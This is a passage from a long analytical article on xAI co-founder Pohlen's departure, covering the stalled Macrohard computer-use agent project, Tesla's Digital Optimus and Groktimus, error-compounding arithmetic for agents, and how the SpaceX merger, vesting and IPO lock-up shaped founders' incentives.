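Pohlen may have left for a similar reason, since his farewell mentioned late nights and his plan to sleep longer. Distance may have made his hours worse. He led a project that Musk considered probably his most important, so he would have had more late meetings than the weekly minimum for a recruit in London, unless he spent those 16 days in California.

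But Pohlen defended hard work in the first lesson he published after leaving, about the 36-hour push before Grok's launch in 2023. In *xAI founding member describes 'grind' to get first Grok model out*, Business Insider quoted him recalling "no drugs, not even caffeine, just pure adrenaline". He wrote that the push took the company from "silence to relevance", and he credited Musk with setting the mission.

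Pohlen probably wouldn't have made a 36-hour shift the first thing he recommended from his time at xAI if overwork had driven him out. His post also counts against the idea that he came to reject the way the company worked.

It is much weaker evidence against tiredness as a reason for leaving. The 2023 sprint had a fixed end, and the team had a product by the following evening. After three years at a similar pace, a person can think the time was well spent and still want to stop.

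### Which explanations fit Pohlen

Musk can't have had Pohlen in mind when he spoke of people suited to a company's early stages. He might have changed his mind over the next 16 days, but he publicly thanked Pohlen, and no report mentions a dispute between them.

The remark could still happen to be true of Pohlen. In a March 2025 post preserved by SuperX, he named a visit to Starbase, SpaceX's site in Texas, as one of his favourite memories of xAI. A few days before the company announced its plans, the founders agreed on their mission there and talked about engineering until late. In his lesson from 2023, he also celebrated a small team. But his main work at xAI was building systems to serve large numbers of customers, which a growing company needs, and he respected that kind of work in others. Writing about Tesla's Optimus robot in May 2025, he called reliable, cheap mass production "infinitely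 harder" than making a single prototype.

There is even less evidence that he left over safety. On 25 December 2025 he replied to a post in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called freedom of speech the foundation of European democracy. He said this was a welcome change and asked when she would start. The joke puts him closer to Musk than to the former employees who wanted more limits on Grok, though he was not commenting on sexual images.

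Pohlen did not leave to start a company, as far as anyone has reported, but other founders did. Constantin noted that Babuschkin raised $1.1 billion in August 2026 for his start-up River AI, and Epochal followed in November.

The pressure over Grok's performance probably reached Pohlen late, because for most of his time at xAI he ran engineers who delivered the models to users, while Ba, Wu and Zhang were closer to the models themselves. His role changed on 10 February, when Musk made him responsible for Macrohard. The project was probably already in difficulty, since xAI reportedly paused it within about two weeks of his leaving (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*). The managers from SpaceX and Tesla may also have begun their audit by then. The Daily Star treats the audit as part of the February overhaul, though no account connects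 it with Pohlen.

His new job is the explanation that best fits the timing, since sixteen days was about long enough for him to find out what it involved. In January 2025 he had praised work at xAI as "just coding and shipping", and in April 2025 he was still writing job interview questions about memory and thread schedulers. Leading the owner's favourite project, a week after a merger and in the same week that two fellow founders left, must have involved a lot of the meetings and politics he had been glad to avoid.

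This is an inference from dates and a few posts, and it is wrong if Pohlen had already decided to leave before 10 February. Musk would then have put him in charge of Macrohard when he was already planning to leave, which is unlikely unless Pohlen had kept his plans to himself. He might have had a reason to, since SpaceX had just exchanged the founders' xAI shares for its own and was heading for a public offering. Tiredness fits either explanation, though it would have been easier to bear in the job he had described in January 2025 than in the one he held in February 2026.

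## Macrohard, the project Pohlen led for 16 days

Musk announced Macrohard in August 2025, about six months before he gave it to Pohlen. He argued on X that because software companies like Microsoft make no physical hardware themselves, "it should be possible to simulate them entirely with AI". Briefly's *XAI's Macrohard project stalls as Tesla ramps up a similar AI agent* includes the quotation in its extracts from a Business Insider report of 11 March 2026, the source of most of what the press knows about the project's troubles. The name is a joke on Microsoft's. xAI applied to trademark it in August 2025, according to Gupta's *'Funny reference to Microsoft'*, and painted MACROHARD on the roof of one of its data centres, according to Molla's *Tesla accelerates AI agent push as xAI’s Macrohard falters*.

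### Why a software company looked easy to copy

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen, typing and clicking. A software company's products are files, and its staff make them this way, so an agent that worked as well as a person could in principle do any job at the company. It could also use the same programs as the staff, without anyone having to adapt them first.

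The argument is more convincing for the jobs than for the company. Microsoft signs contracts, answers to courts and regulators, and has customers whose offices already run on its programs. A perfect copy of its workforce would start with none of that. But xAI could still build something valuable even if it fell well short of copying Microsoft. Business Insider described the aim more modestly, as an AI white-collar worker.

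SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors in its coming share sale, includes both ambitions in its definition of Macrohard. The project is meant to help people operate computers, imitate digital workflows, and "create a fully AI-operated software company", the only one of these goals that depends on Musk's argument being right.

### How an agent enters an invoice

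Suppose a manager asks a computer-use agent to enter a supplier's invoice for £1,840 in the accounts program. Under the usual method, the agent works in a loop:

1. A control program takes a picture of the screen and sends it to the AI model, with the instruction and a list of what the agent has done so far.
2. The model works out what the picture shows, in this case an inbox with the supplier's message third from the top. It then writes down one action, such as a left click 640 pixels from the left edge and 310 from the top.
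3. The control program moves the mouse there, clicks, waits a moment and takes another picture.

The next screenshot should show the open message, so the model clicks on the attachment. In later rounds it reads the amount, switches to the accounts program, opens a blank bill, picks the supplier from a list, types the amount, sets the due date and saves. This work would take a clerk a couple of minutes but might require 35 separate decisions from the agent. *刚刚，马斯克AI拿“FSD”直播打《暗黑4》，自动驾驶变自动代打！* (henry, 2026) explains that most desktop agents, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, repeat this cycle of screenshot, thought and action.

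Any of the 35 decisions can go wrong. The click may land a few pixels off and select a supplier with a similar name. The page may still be loading when the control program takes its picture, and the button may move before the mouse reaches it. Some of these mistakes are obvious in the next picture, and a good agent goes back. Others are dangerous because they look normal. If the model reads £1,840 as £1,340 and types that, the next picture shows a plausible number in the right box, and every later step uses the wrong amount.

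The effect on long tasks is severe even when mistakes are rare. If the agent makes an error that it never corrects on a share e of its steps, and the errors are independent of one another, its chance of getting through n steps without one is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

| Uncorrected errors | 10 steps | 35 steps (the invoice) | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of steps | 60% | 17% | 0.6% | Almost 0 |
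| 1% of steps | 90% | 70% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% of steps | 99% | 97% | 90% | 61% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would still spoil three invoices in ten. Errors would compound further across a company, because one person's output is the next person's input. If a software release took 20 tasks in a row and agents got each one right 90% of the time, the release would succeed 12% of the time.

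Real companies survive human error rates because people notice mistakes and fix them, and agents can do some of this too. If the agent repairs a share r of its errors, the formula becomes

P = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps, repairing nine in ten of those errors raises its chance of finishing 100 steps from 37% to 90%. Teaching it to check its work this well therefore helps as much as making it ten times more accurate. These figures assume that errors are independent, which on average understates the chance of success. Errors cluster in awkward programs, so an agent with the same overall error rate will almost always complete some tasks and almost always fail at others. Handing over a whole company is still hard, because the agent has to handle the awkward programs too.

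### The 600 contractors

A model learns to use a computer partly from examples. xAI had more than 600 outside contractors working on data collection for Macrohard, according to Choo, a reporter for the Korean site DigitalToday. He does not describe their tasks, but contractors in this field usually do ordinary office work while a program records their screens, clicks and typing. Molla's description of Macrohard's training as screenshot-based fits that method. Each example would then be a screenshot paired with the action the person took next.

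Examples of this kind make the arithmetic above worse because competent people rarely get lost, so their recordings contain few screens where a task has started to go wrong. When the trained agent makes a mistake, it faces a situation it seldom saw in training and is more likely to make another.

At DeepMind, Pohlen's Atari program and AlphaStar both learned from human examples and from their own play, including their mistakes. That made him a better choice for Macrohard than his recent work on servers might suggest. But a program can use a game's score to judge its own attempts. Accounting software doesn't score invoices, so somebody has to build a check for every kind of task before an agent can practise on it.

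In February 2026 xAI stopped the contractors' work. Choo reports that an internal memo attributed the stoppage to several defects in the model and called for changes to how xAI collected the data. The company expected the work to resume within two to four weeks, but it had not resumed by the week of 11 March.

If more data could have fixed the defect, xAI would have had reason to hire more contractors. Instead it sent them away, so it probably thought it had been collecting the wrong kind of data. It may already have planned to switch from screenshots to continuous video, the method Tesla was using. Screenshots are of limited use for that because they leave out everything that happens between clicks. The accounts of the memo are not detailed enough to confirm this.

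### Three leaders gone in one month

Company insiders told Business Insider that Macrohard had had several leaders and had struggled to scale up since its launch. Musk had also criticised its progress, according to Briefly. The Information reported in *How xAI Plans to Automate White-Collar Workers* that an xAI engineer talked about automating office work on a podcast and left the company shortly after the episode came out. The Information considered the interview notable because AI start-ups seldom discuss the problems in building such products or the results of trying them on their own staff.

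The decisive events fall within about six weeks.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | Tesla discloses that it has invested $2 billion in xAI |
| Early February | Two Macrohard leaders leave xAI |
| February, exact day not reported | xAI stops the contractors' data work |
| 10 February | Musk presents Pohlen as Macrohard's leader |
| 26 February | Pohlen announces that he has left |
| Month to 11 March | More than a dozen engineers leave |
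| 11 March | Business Insider reports that the project has stalled and that Tesla is taking over some of its work |
| 11 March, a few hours later | Musk calls Macrohard a joint project of xAI and Tesla |

The two earlier leaders' departure dates are approximate. Business Insider's sources put both exits in February and before Pohlen's appointment, which leaves only the first ten days of the month. The number of engineers is a minimum because it covers only people who had named Macrohard as their project on X or LinkedIn. There were nearly two dozen of them, and most had left xAI or changed teams by 11 March. Molla also mentions an apparent hiring freeze, so xAI was not replacing the people it lost.

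xAI told employees that the team behind Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, would take over some of Macrohard's remaining work and computing capacity, according to *Macrohard*, Knobloch's article on the German site heise summarizing the Business Insider report.

### Did Pohlen's exit stall the project?

Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in Fortune that the loss of talent had stalled Macrohard, and that the project had been paused "in the past days" as Pohlen left. This explanation has some merit. A project that loses three leaders in a month is in trouble whatever its technical state, and an engineer who sees a founder give up after 16 days has a good reason to look for another team. More than a dozen engineers left in a month that covers nearly all of Pohlen's time in charge and the two weeks after it.

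But xAI had most likely stopped collecting data by the time Pohlen left, and possibly by the time he started. Choo and Knobloch, working from the same Business Insider report, mention only a suspension of the data work, which Choo dates to February. He also says that the work was still suspended despite the plan to resume in two to four weeks, which suggests that the deadline had passed. Counting back from 11 March, a two-week pause would have begun by 25 February, the day before Pohlen's farewell, and a four-week pause by 11 February, the day after his appointment. Nobody could have introduced the model defects described in the memo and had them diagnosed in 16 days.

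The opposite reading, that a failing project drove Pohlen out, fits the dates much better. He took over a team that had just lost two leaders, with a model that did not work well enough and a data operation that had stopped or was about to. He later said that a small team needs a clear goal and clear means to succeed, and Macrohard had only the goal because xAI was still changing the means. But no statement from Pohlen or his colleagues about his motive supports this reading. New leaders are also often brought in to fix troubled projects, and Pohlen, who looked back fondly on a 36-hour push to launch Grok, might have enjoyed the work.

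Tesla's involvement in Macrohard may help explain why Pohlen left. In his post of 11 March, Musk described the project as part of Tesla's investment agreement with xAI, which dates from January. If that is accurate, Musk already intended to share Macrohard with Tesla's engineers when Pohlen accepted it. Pohlen may have learnt during those 16 days how much of the project would go to Tesla, and few founders would want to stay for that. However, Musk posted only hours after the Business Insider story appeared, and he had an obvious interest in presenting a retreat as a plan. SpaceX's filing two months later also makes the January agreement look very loose.

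The most likely sequence is therefore that Macrohard got into difficulty under its earlier leaders, this helped push Pohlen out, and his exit sped up the loss of engineers. There is good evidence that the difficulty began under the earlier leaders. That it helped push Pohlen out is a guess based on timing, and the known facts are also consistent with his simply being tired.

### Digital Optimus, the design that replaced it

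Tesla had been building its own computer-use agent, Digital Optimus, named after its humanoid robot. In Musk's joint project, Grok uses its broad knowledge to decide what to do next, and Tesla's agent carries out those steps on the computer, working only from the past five seconds of screen video and of mouse and keyboard actions. Musk compared Grok to a much more advanced version of turn-by-turn navigation software. Electrek's *Musk confirms xAI-Tesla joint ‘Digital Optimus’ project* reports that he also borrowed the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, instinctive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2).

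The main difference from the screenshot loop is that Digital Optimus processes screen video continuously. An agent that takes three seconds to process a screenshot and choose a click misses anything that changes in that time. This hardly matters with an invoice, which stays still, but it matters a great deal on a motorway, where a car covers about 90 metres in three seconds. Tesla's engineers had spent years training a network to steer from a continuous stream of camera images. At 30 images a second, five seconds of screen video contains 150 images, where the older method would have one or two.

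Constant feedback also changes which errors build up, largely removing small slips in execution from the formula. If the mouse pointer drifts to the left of a button, the agent sees the drift as it happens and corrects it, just as a driver makes small steering corrections that nobody counts as mistakes. A slow page no longer causes errors, because the agent can watch it load.

An agent that misreads the amount on an invoice as £1,340 will still type £1,340 smoothly. The five-second window adds another risk, because the invoice is no longer in the agent's memory by the time the accounts program is open. Grok has to have recorded the amount, pass it on at the right moment and detect any wrong figure that appears. This exchange of information between the two systems is probably the hard part of the design. Musk's comparison with navigation makes it look easier than it is, because a payment to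 the wrong supplier is harder to correct than a missed turning.

Tesla's experience may also transfer less well than it seems. Its driving software learnt from a huge fleet of customers' cars. In October 2026 Musk complained that the Optimus robot has no such fleet to gather training data (胡, 2026, *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*). Digital Optimus seems to have the same problem, and with the contractors gone, xAI has lost one way of dealing with it.

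Cost was the other attraction. The fast half runs on AI4, the chip in Tesla's cars, which Musk priced at $650, and the system uses xAI's much more expensive Nvidia hardware sparingly. Choo describes plans to borrow the chips of parked Teslas and to install several million dedicated units at charging stations, where about 7 gigawatts of power is available. This makes sense if most of an office job is routine clicking that needs little thought, but the system would use the expensive hardware much more if Grok had to check every figure.

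Musk claimed that no other company could yet do this. He may have been right about real-time control of a computer, but the claim was doubtful even then for office work, because Anthropic had launched Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, and followed it with 11 plugins for particular professions. Gupta reports that shares in major IT companies plunged in response in February, the month Pohlen took over Macrohard and left it.

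### Tesla's $2 billion and the shareholders' lawsuit

Tesla invested in a funding round that valued xAI at $230 billion, so it got a little under 1% of the company. Within weeks SpaceX had bought xAI, and Tesla's stake became 18,990,195 SpaceX shares, according to Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done* (2026). In 2025 xAI also bought $506 million worth of goods and services from Tesla, mostly large batteries for its data centres.

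Some Tesla shareholders had already objected to xAI. In June 2024 the Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund sued Musk in the Delaware Court of Chancery for breach of fiduciary duty, the obligation of directors to put their company's interests before their own. The fund alleges that he diverted AI staff, Nvidia chips and his own attention from Tesla to xAI, in which he had a large stake. It wants the court to order him to give that stake to Tesla.

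Musk maintained that Tesla and xAI did different things. In September 2024, after a newspaper reported talks about Tesla paying for xAI's models, he wrote that there was "no need to license anything from xAI". He added that those models were too large to run on the computers in Tesla's cars.

Electrek, which is often critical of Musk, said the Digital Optimus announcement helped the plaintiffs. It argued that if Tesla's agent needs Grok for reasoning, Musk should have built Grok at Tesla. It also noted that xAI executives told investors in January 2026 that they wanted to develop AI to power robots like Tesla's Optimus.

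The announcement weakens the claim that the companies had nothing to offer each other, but it does not settle the lawsuit, which depends on whether the opportunity belonged to Tesla in 2023. Two firms can find a use for each other three years later without either having stolen from the other. Musk's point about size also still holds, since in the joint design Grok runs in data centres and only the small, fast agent runs on the car chip.

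SpaceX's filing of 20 May 2026 gives Tesla's shareholders a more recent reason to complain. SpaceX told its investors that Macrohard was in its "very early stages", and that it and Tesla had not finalised the financial terms, the intellectual property rights or how long they would work together. Tesla therefore did not know what share of the product it would own, four months after paying $2 billion and two months after its engineers had begun taking over the work. Electrek remarked that Macrohard had arrived conveniently in time for the share sale. The filing is also hard to reconcile with Musk's statement that the project was part of an investment agreement, unless the agreement said very little about it.

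A merger between SpaceX and Tesla could make the question of ownership irrelevant. 胡 reported that Musk said on 20 October that each company had set up a special committee, but stressed that a merger was not certain and would need the shareholders' support. A merger would not resolve the fund's complaint about what Musk did in 2023.

### Groktimus and the office agents of late 2026

The joint project had a target of September or October 2026, according to Choo. Its first public demonstration was on 1 December. A model called Groktimus played *Diablo IV* live with human players for three hours, Imperatrice (2026) reported in *L'IA de Tesla et SpaceX a passé trois heures à jouer*. According to henry, Groktimus came from Digital Optimus. In October it could get through half of the game's campaign, and in November it reached one of the harder difficulty levels while running on the AI4 chip.

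*Diablo IV* is a fast action game in which a player who stops to think for a few seconds dies. Groktimus played a level-41 character in a team with three people, finished a quest and returned to town to collect the reward. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, said Groktimus uses the same technology as the company's self-driving software and its robot, taking in video and producing mouse and keyboard actions. It has no access to the game's internal data.

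Some viewers doubted what they saw, and a few Korean viewers thought a human had briefly taken over. A panel on the screen showed which keys were active, but a script or a hidden person could have sent those inputs to the game. Nobody has produced evidence of a trick, and Musk had warned two days earlier that the stream might be embarrassing, which would be odd if it were staged.

Even if the demonstration is taken at face value, it covers the half of Macrohard that offices need least. In *Diablo*, speed matters most and mistakes matter little, because a dead character comes back, whereas an invoice needs accuracy more than speed. According to kv.by's *Tesla и SpaceX представили ИИ-модель Groktimus*, the developers next want the model to compile financial reports, update websites and work in graphics programs. These tasks are closer to the original idea.

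The two accounts disagree about whether Grok was doing the planning. henry describes Grok as the system's commander, already in place, whereas kv.by reports that the developers hoped to combine the two halves in future. kv.by is probably right, because henry's description repeats Musk's wording from March, when the project was only a plan. If so, the two halves had still not been publicly combined nine months after Musk announced the joint project.

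The screenshot method has done better elsewhere than its treatment at xAI would suggest. henry, who finds it hopeless for action games, accepts that agents from Anthropic and OpenAI can use it to fill in forms and work through web pages, which is much of a clerk's work. But to enter the 35-step invoice correctly nine times in ten, an agent can leave an uncorrected error on only about 0.3% of its steps. Since rivals were selling office agents that worked from still pictures, the method alone can't explain why Macrohard stalled. The defects in the model and the constant change of leaders are more likely causes.

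xAI's owner now sells an office agent too, and it came from somewhere else. Grok Bot, which went on sale in an early test version on 11 August 2026, has its own computer in the cloud, signs in to a customer's programs and comes back when a job is finished or needs approval. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) says that teams inside the company had already used it for sales, marketing campaigns and fixing bugs. It can also work on websites that offer no convenient connection for other software, which was the whole point of a computer-use agent. But it began at Cursor, a maker of coding tools, under the code name Sand, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot is in early beta*, and only part of it was built on SpaceXAI's computers. Engadget advises new users to start with low-risk tasks and to keep human approval switched on for anything that sends a message or alters a record.

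## How the SpaceX merger changed the financial case for staying

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026 and paid almost entirely in its own stock, so any xAI shares Pohlen held had become SpaceX shares eight days before he took over Macrohard on 10 February. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) put SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. *S&C Advises xAI in Acquisition by SpaceX in Historic $250 Billion Deal* (2026), from xAI's law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, gives the same figure for xAI. The News reported that the deal was the largest takeover on record, ahead of Vodafone's $203 billion purchase of Mannesmann in 2000.

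### What an xAI share was worth

Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. Reuters reported this rate the next day in *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026), and SpaceX confirmed it in its amended share prospectus of 3 June, *S-1/A#2*. Eligible staff could instead take $75.46 in cash for each xAI share. Dividing $75.46 by 0.1433 gives $526.59 per SpaceX share, close to the $527 a source gave The News on the day.

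On 4 May SpaceX split each of its shares into five. Adjusted for the split, one xAI share corresponds to 0.7165 of a SpaceX share, and the merger price was $105.32 per SpaceX share. All SpaceX share prices and share counts below are adjusted the same way.

The terms were not especially generous to xAI's shareholders. The merger priced their shares at $75.46, the same price investors had paid in xAI's last funding round. Press reports had put xAI's value at $230 billion before the merger. The extra $20 billion in the merger valuation is probably just the money raised in that round, which Fortune (2026) put at $20 billion. SpaceX's valuation had risen to $1 trillion from $800 billion in a recent sale of insiders' shares. At the older valuation, xAI's shareholders would have received 25% more SpaceX stock.

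Musk controlled both companies, so independent owners did not negotiate the two prices. He had combined his businesses before. Tesla bought SolarCity, a solar company founded by his cousins, and xAI paid $33 billion in shares for X.

### Why xAI needed a richer parent

SpaceX published its prospectus on 20 May, seven weeks after filing it confidentially with the US regulator, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). It gave outsiders a detailed look at xAI's finances, though SpaceX reports xAI and X together as one AI segment. The amended version has these figures:

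| AI segment, including X | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.96 billion | $2.62 billion | $3.20 billion |
| Research and development | $0.19 billion | $1.18 billion | $5.06 billion |
| Operating loss | $3.97 billion | $1.56 billion | $6.36 billion |
| Capital spending | $0.46 billion | $5.63 billion | $12.73 billion |

Most of the 2023 loss was a write-down of assets, but the 2025 loss came from running the business. The segment spent about three dollars for every dollar of revenue, not counting most of the cost of its new data centres.

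Much of the revenue came from X. Grok reached paying users only in November 2023, so nearly all of that year's $2.96 billion must have come from X. Two years later, the total was just $240 million higher. Grok may have earned more than that if X's own sales fell, but the combined figures don't show whether they did.

The segment used roughly $14.5 billion of cash in 2025. Its operating loss was $6.36 billion, but that included $3.57 billion of depreciation and $1.06 billion of stock-based pay, neither of which uses cash. Without them the loss was about $1.7 billion, and capital spending made up the rest of the total. At that rate the $20 billion funding round would have lasted less than 17 months, and capital spending had more than doubled in a year.

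SpaceX's Connectivity segment, mainly the Starlink satellite internet service, made an operating profit of $4.42 billion in 2025. That would not have covered xAI's spending either, but it made lenders far more willing to lend. In June 2025 xAI had borrowed $1 billion at 7.25 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, and another $4 billion at a fixed 12.5%, or $500 million a year in interest. In March 2026 SpaceX took out a $20 billion loan at between 0.75 and 1.75 points above the same benchmark. It used the money to repay xAI's loans and older X loans, despite $1.16 billion in early repayment penalties.

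The merger therefore made xAI much less likely to run out of money. It also weakened the link between the founders' work and their wealth. xAI made up a fifth of the combined company's value, and most of the value came from rockets and satellites, which xAI's founders could do nothing about. If a founder's work made xAI worth 10% more, his shares would have risen by 10% before the merger but only about 2% after it.

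### Three years into a four-year schedule

Companies like xAI pay early staff largely in shares, which the staff come to own gradually through vesting. An employee who leaves keeps the vested shares and normally forfeits the rest. SpaceX says restricted shares, one of several kinds of award, usually vest over four years, with a quarter vesting after the first year and the rest in monthly instalments.

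A takeover can speed up vesting if the contracts provide for it. xAI had issued a customer warrants to buy shares at a very low price, and these all vested when the merger closed. Under the general terms, unvested staff awards instead became SpaceX awards on the same schedule as before, so an employee ordinarily had to keep working to receive the rest.

Suppose an engineer joined in March 2023 and received 480,000 restricted xAI shares on this schedule. The numbers are invented and ignore tax. By March 2026 he has served 36 of 48 months and owns 360,000 shares. He will receive the remaining 120,000 at 10,000 a month if he stays.

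| Hypothetical engineer after three years | At the merger price | At the later public offering price of $135 |
|---|---|---|
| Vested: 360,000 xAI shares, now 257,940 SpaceX shares | $27.2 million | $34.8 million |
| Unvested: 120,000 xAI shares, now 85,980 SpaceX shares | $9.1 million | $11.6 million |
| One more month of work | $0.75 million | $0.97 million |

He would give up $9.1 million by leaving, which is a lot of money for a year's work, but it matters less to him than it would have earlier. After the first year, someone who has served m months owns m/48 of the grant, so staying to the end multiplies his holding by 48/m. Staying would have quadrupled his holding after one year and doubled it after two. After three years, it adds a third to an already large holding.

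The planned public offering gives the engineer less reason to stay than one might expect, because his vested shares rise with the price whether or not he still works there. On the day of the merger, The News reported that SpaceX planned to go public that year at a value of more than $1.5 trillion, at least 20% above the merger valuation. In this example, his vested shares gain about $7.7 million between the merger and the offering. Staying from March until the offering in June would earn him three more instalments, worth $2.9 million at the offering price.

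A public offering is a much stronger reason to wait for employees whose share units vest only if the company is sold or listed on a stock exchange, because they may lose all of them by leaving before then. X gave its whole staff units of this kind in March 2023, but dropped the condition in 2025. There is no sign that xAI's founders had such awards, and the sale to SpaceX might have satisfied the condition anyway.

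Someone who cares only about money and has no better offer would still do better to stay. At $0.75 million a month, few engineers would earn more elsewhere. The merger made leaving easier to afford by giving the shares a price and a likely date for selling them, but it gave nobody a positive reason to go.

### The cash offer, and what Pohlen may have owned

The merger also let current and former xAI employees sell shares immediately, and they sold $2.41 billion worth to SpaceX in the first quarter of 2026. The engineer in the example, if eligible, could have sold his vested shares for $27.2 million and left without worrying about the stock market. Selling turned out to be the worse choice, because a share exchanged for SpaceX stock was worth $96.73 at the offering price, 28% more than the $75.46 in cash. But in February nobody could be sure that the offering would go ahead or at what price.

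The size of Pohlen's stake, his vesting terms and whether he took any cash are not public. If he had the usual four-year schedule from March 2023, nearly three quarters of his grant had vested when he left. But founders often negotiate their own terms, such as extra vesting if they lose their jobs after a takeover, or a vesting start date before the company existed.

SpaceX's table of share awards contains one clue to what founders might lose. Holders forfeited or otherwise gave up 42 million restricted shares in 2025, and 34 million were still unvested at the end of the year. These shares were worth practically nothing when granted, which rules out SpaceX's own stock and suggests they went to xAI's first employees. At the merger price, the shares given up would have been worth about $4.4 billion and the unvested ones $3.6 billion.

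SpaceX doesn't name the holders of the cancelled shares. Christian Szegedy and Igor Babuschkin both left in 2025, and their unvested shares could account for much of the cancelled total. If so, at least one founder gave up a sum most people would find very hard to refuse, before any merger or cash offer. The 34 million unvested shares would also suggest that those who left in early 2026 still had a lot to lose.

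Money probably helped determine when Pohlen could comfortably leave, but it does not explain why he wanted to. If he had been thinking mainly of his shares, he could have stayed in London for another year and collected the rest. The timing also fits vesting poorly, because with monthly instalments no especially large payment would have been due at three years, in late February.

### The public offering and the lock-up

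SpaceX priced its initial public offering at $135 a share on 11 June (*Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). Trading began on the Nasdaq the next day, 15 weeks after Pohlen's farewell. By the time the offering closed on 15 June, SpaceX had sold 638.9 million shares and raised about $85.7 billion (*Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). At $135 a share, the company was worth roughly $1.8 trillion.

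A lock-up prevented existing shareholders from selling straight away. Fortune (2026) explained that lock-ups stop insiders from selling large numbers of shares in a company's first months of trading and reassure new buyers that the people who know the company best are keeping their shares. Lock-ups usually end for all shares after 180 days, and the price often falls when they do. Airbnb, DoorDash, Reddit and Snowflake all shortened or staggered theirs, and SpaceX's is far more complicated.

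Most holders came under a 180-day lock-up with early releases. Webull, a share-trading platform, reposted a calendar of the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Share of the holding released |
|---|---|
| 6 August, after the first results | 20%, or 30% if the price had stayed high enough |
| 20 August | 7% |
| 9 September | 7% |
| 24 September | 7% |
| 9 October | 7% |
| 24 October | 7% |
| After the third-quarter results | 28% |
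| 8 December | The remainder |

The extra 10% in August depended on the shares closing at or above $175.50, which is 30% above the offering price, on five of the ten trading days up to the results. Some large shareholders agreed to a longer lock-up that ends after the second-quarter 2027 results. Musk cannot sell for 366 days and gets no early releases.

Under the 180-day schedule, the engineer in the example could sell a fifth of his 257,940 shares in August. That fifth would be worth about $7 million at the offering price. At least 83% of his shares would be free to sell by the end of the autumn, but his proceeds would depend on the market price when he sold. The New York Times' *SpaceX’s bumpy ride on the stock market may get bumpier* reported that current and former SpaceX employees were closely watching the swings in the share price as the first release approached.

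The lock-up covers former employees as well as current ones, and every share that existed before the offering came under some restriction. A founder would wait equally long to sell whether he stayed at xAI or left, so vesting was the only financial reward for staying. Leaving could even make selling slightly simpler, because securities law limits how many shares people who control a company may sell in any three months, and a former team leader would be unlikely to count as one of them.

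SpaceX had also bought shares privately from current and former employees in earlier years, spending $522 million in 2025. Sellers had to have held their shares for more than six months. So someone who left the group before the offering might have been able to sell shares without waiting for it.

The prospectus has little else about people who had left. Among the risks, SpaceX warned that a tight labour market had made hiring harder, particularly in AI, and that "continued turnover may impact employee morale" as it tried to expand that business. It added that it had lost employees to competitors before recovering the cost of recruiting and training them. Such warnings are standard in share prospectuses. SpaceX did not name any of its AI business's founders in this passage, but all eleven had left by then, so the specific mention of AI is not surprising.

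### What founders could raise elsewhere

Investors' enthusiasm for new AI companies gave xAI's staff an alternative to weigh against their unvested shares. In January 2026, the month before Pohlen left, a start-up only a few months old, Humans&, raised $480 million at a valuation of $4.48 billion. Its founders included two former xAI researchers, Eric Zelikman and Yuchen He, neither of whom was among the original eleven.

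The founders' own companies came later. Babuschkin raised $1.1 billion for River AI in August 2026, and Zhang, Dai and Kroiss launched Epochal in November with a reported $100 million.

These sums belong to the companies, and a founder personally gets only a stake. Suppose the engineer in the example leaves to start a company that investors value at $400 million, and he owns 15% of it, vesting over four years. His stake is worth $60 million on paper, or $1.25 million for each month of work, compared with $0.75 million a month at xAI. But nobody will buy the start-up's shares for years, and they may end up worthless. If he discounts them by more than 40% for that risk, he is better off staying at xAI.

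The case for leaving gets stronger as the old grant runs out. In March 2027 the engineer's monthly income from it would stop unless SpaceX gave him new shares, while a new company would still have most of its four years to run. He might also value running his own business, or expect investors to be less keen in a year.

River AI and Epochal had not yet raised their money in February, so they cannot have tempted Pohlen. But the market that later financed them was already visible, and Humans& had shown that time at xAI impressed investors. Pohlen would have been an attractive founder for a company building computing systems for AI. But his first plan was to sleep, so he probably did not have $100 million waiting for him.

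### Bernstein's study of inventors who leave

The economist Shai Bernstein examined how public offerings affect inventors in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015). He studied American firms that had filed for an offering between 1985 and 2003, some of which completed it while others withdrew and stayed private. Simply comparing listed companies with private ones would not have isolated the effect of going public, because companies choose when to do it, often just after a burst of success.

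Even those two groups might differ, since a weak firm may be more likely to withdraw. So he used how the Nasdaq moved in the two months after each filing. More firms withdrew when the market fell, for reasons that had little to do with the quality of their research, so he could treat a falling market as something close to a random draw that kept some firms private.

Firms that went public produced about as many patents as before, but the new patents received roughly 40% fewer citations from later patents. This was partly because skilled inventors became more likely to leave after the offering, and those who stayed produced less influential work than before. The firms made up for some of this by hiring new inventors and buying technology from outside.

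SpaceX resembles those firms in some ways. xAI's founders became able to sell their shares and then left, and in April 2026 SpaceX secured an option to buy Cursor, the maker of coding tools, for $60 billion in stock. But Bernstein's inventors left after their companies had gone public, whereas the last of xAI's founders left 11 weeks before SpaceX's shares began trading. Four of the eleven had left or stepped back before the merger. If the opportunity to sell mattered at xAI, the cash offer in February probably mattered more than the public offering in June.

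Stock market pressure on managers is also a poor explanation for xAI. Bernstein found that the quality of innovation fell less at firms where the chief executive also chaired the board and so had less to fear from shareholders. Musk holds both positions at SpaceX and controls a majority of the votes, and he was demanding fast results from xAI long before its finances were public.

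## What xAI did after its founders left

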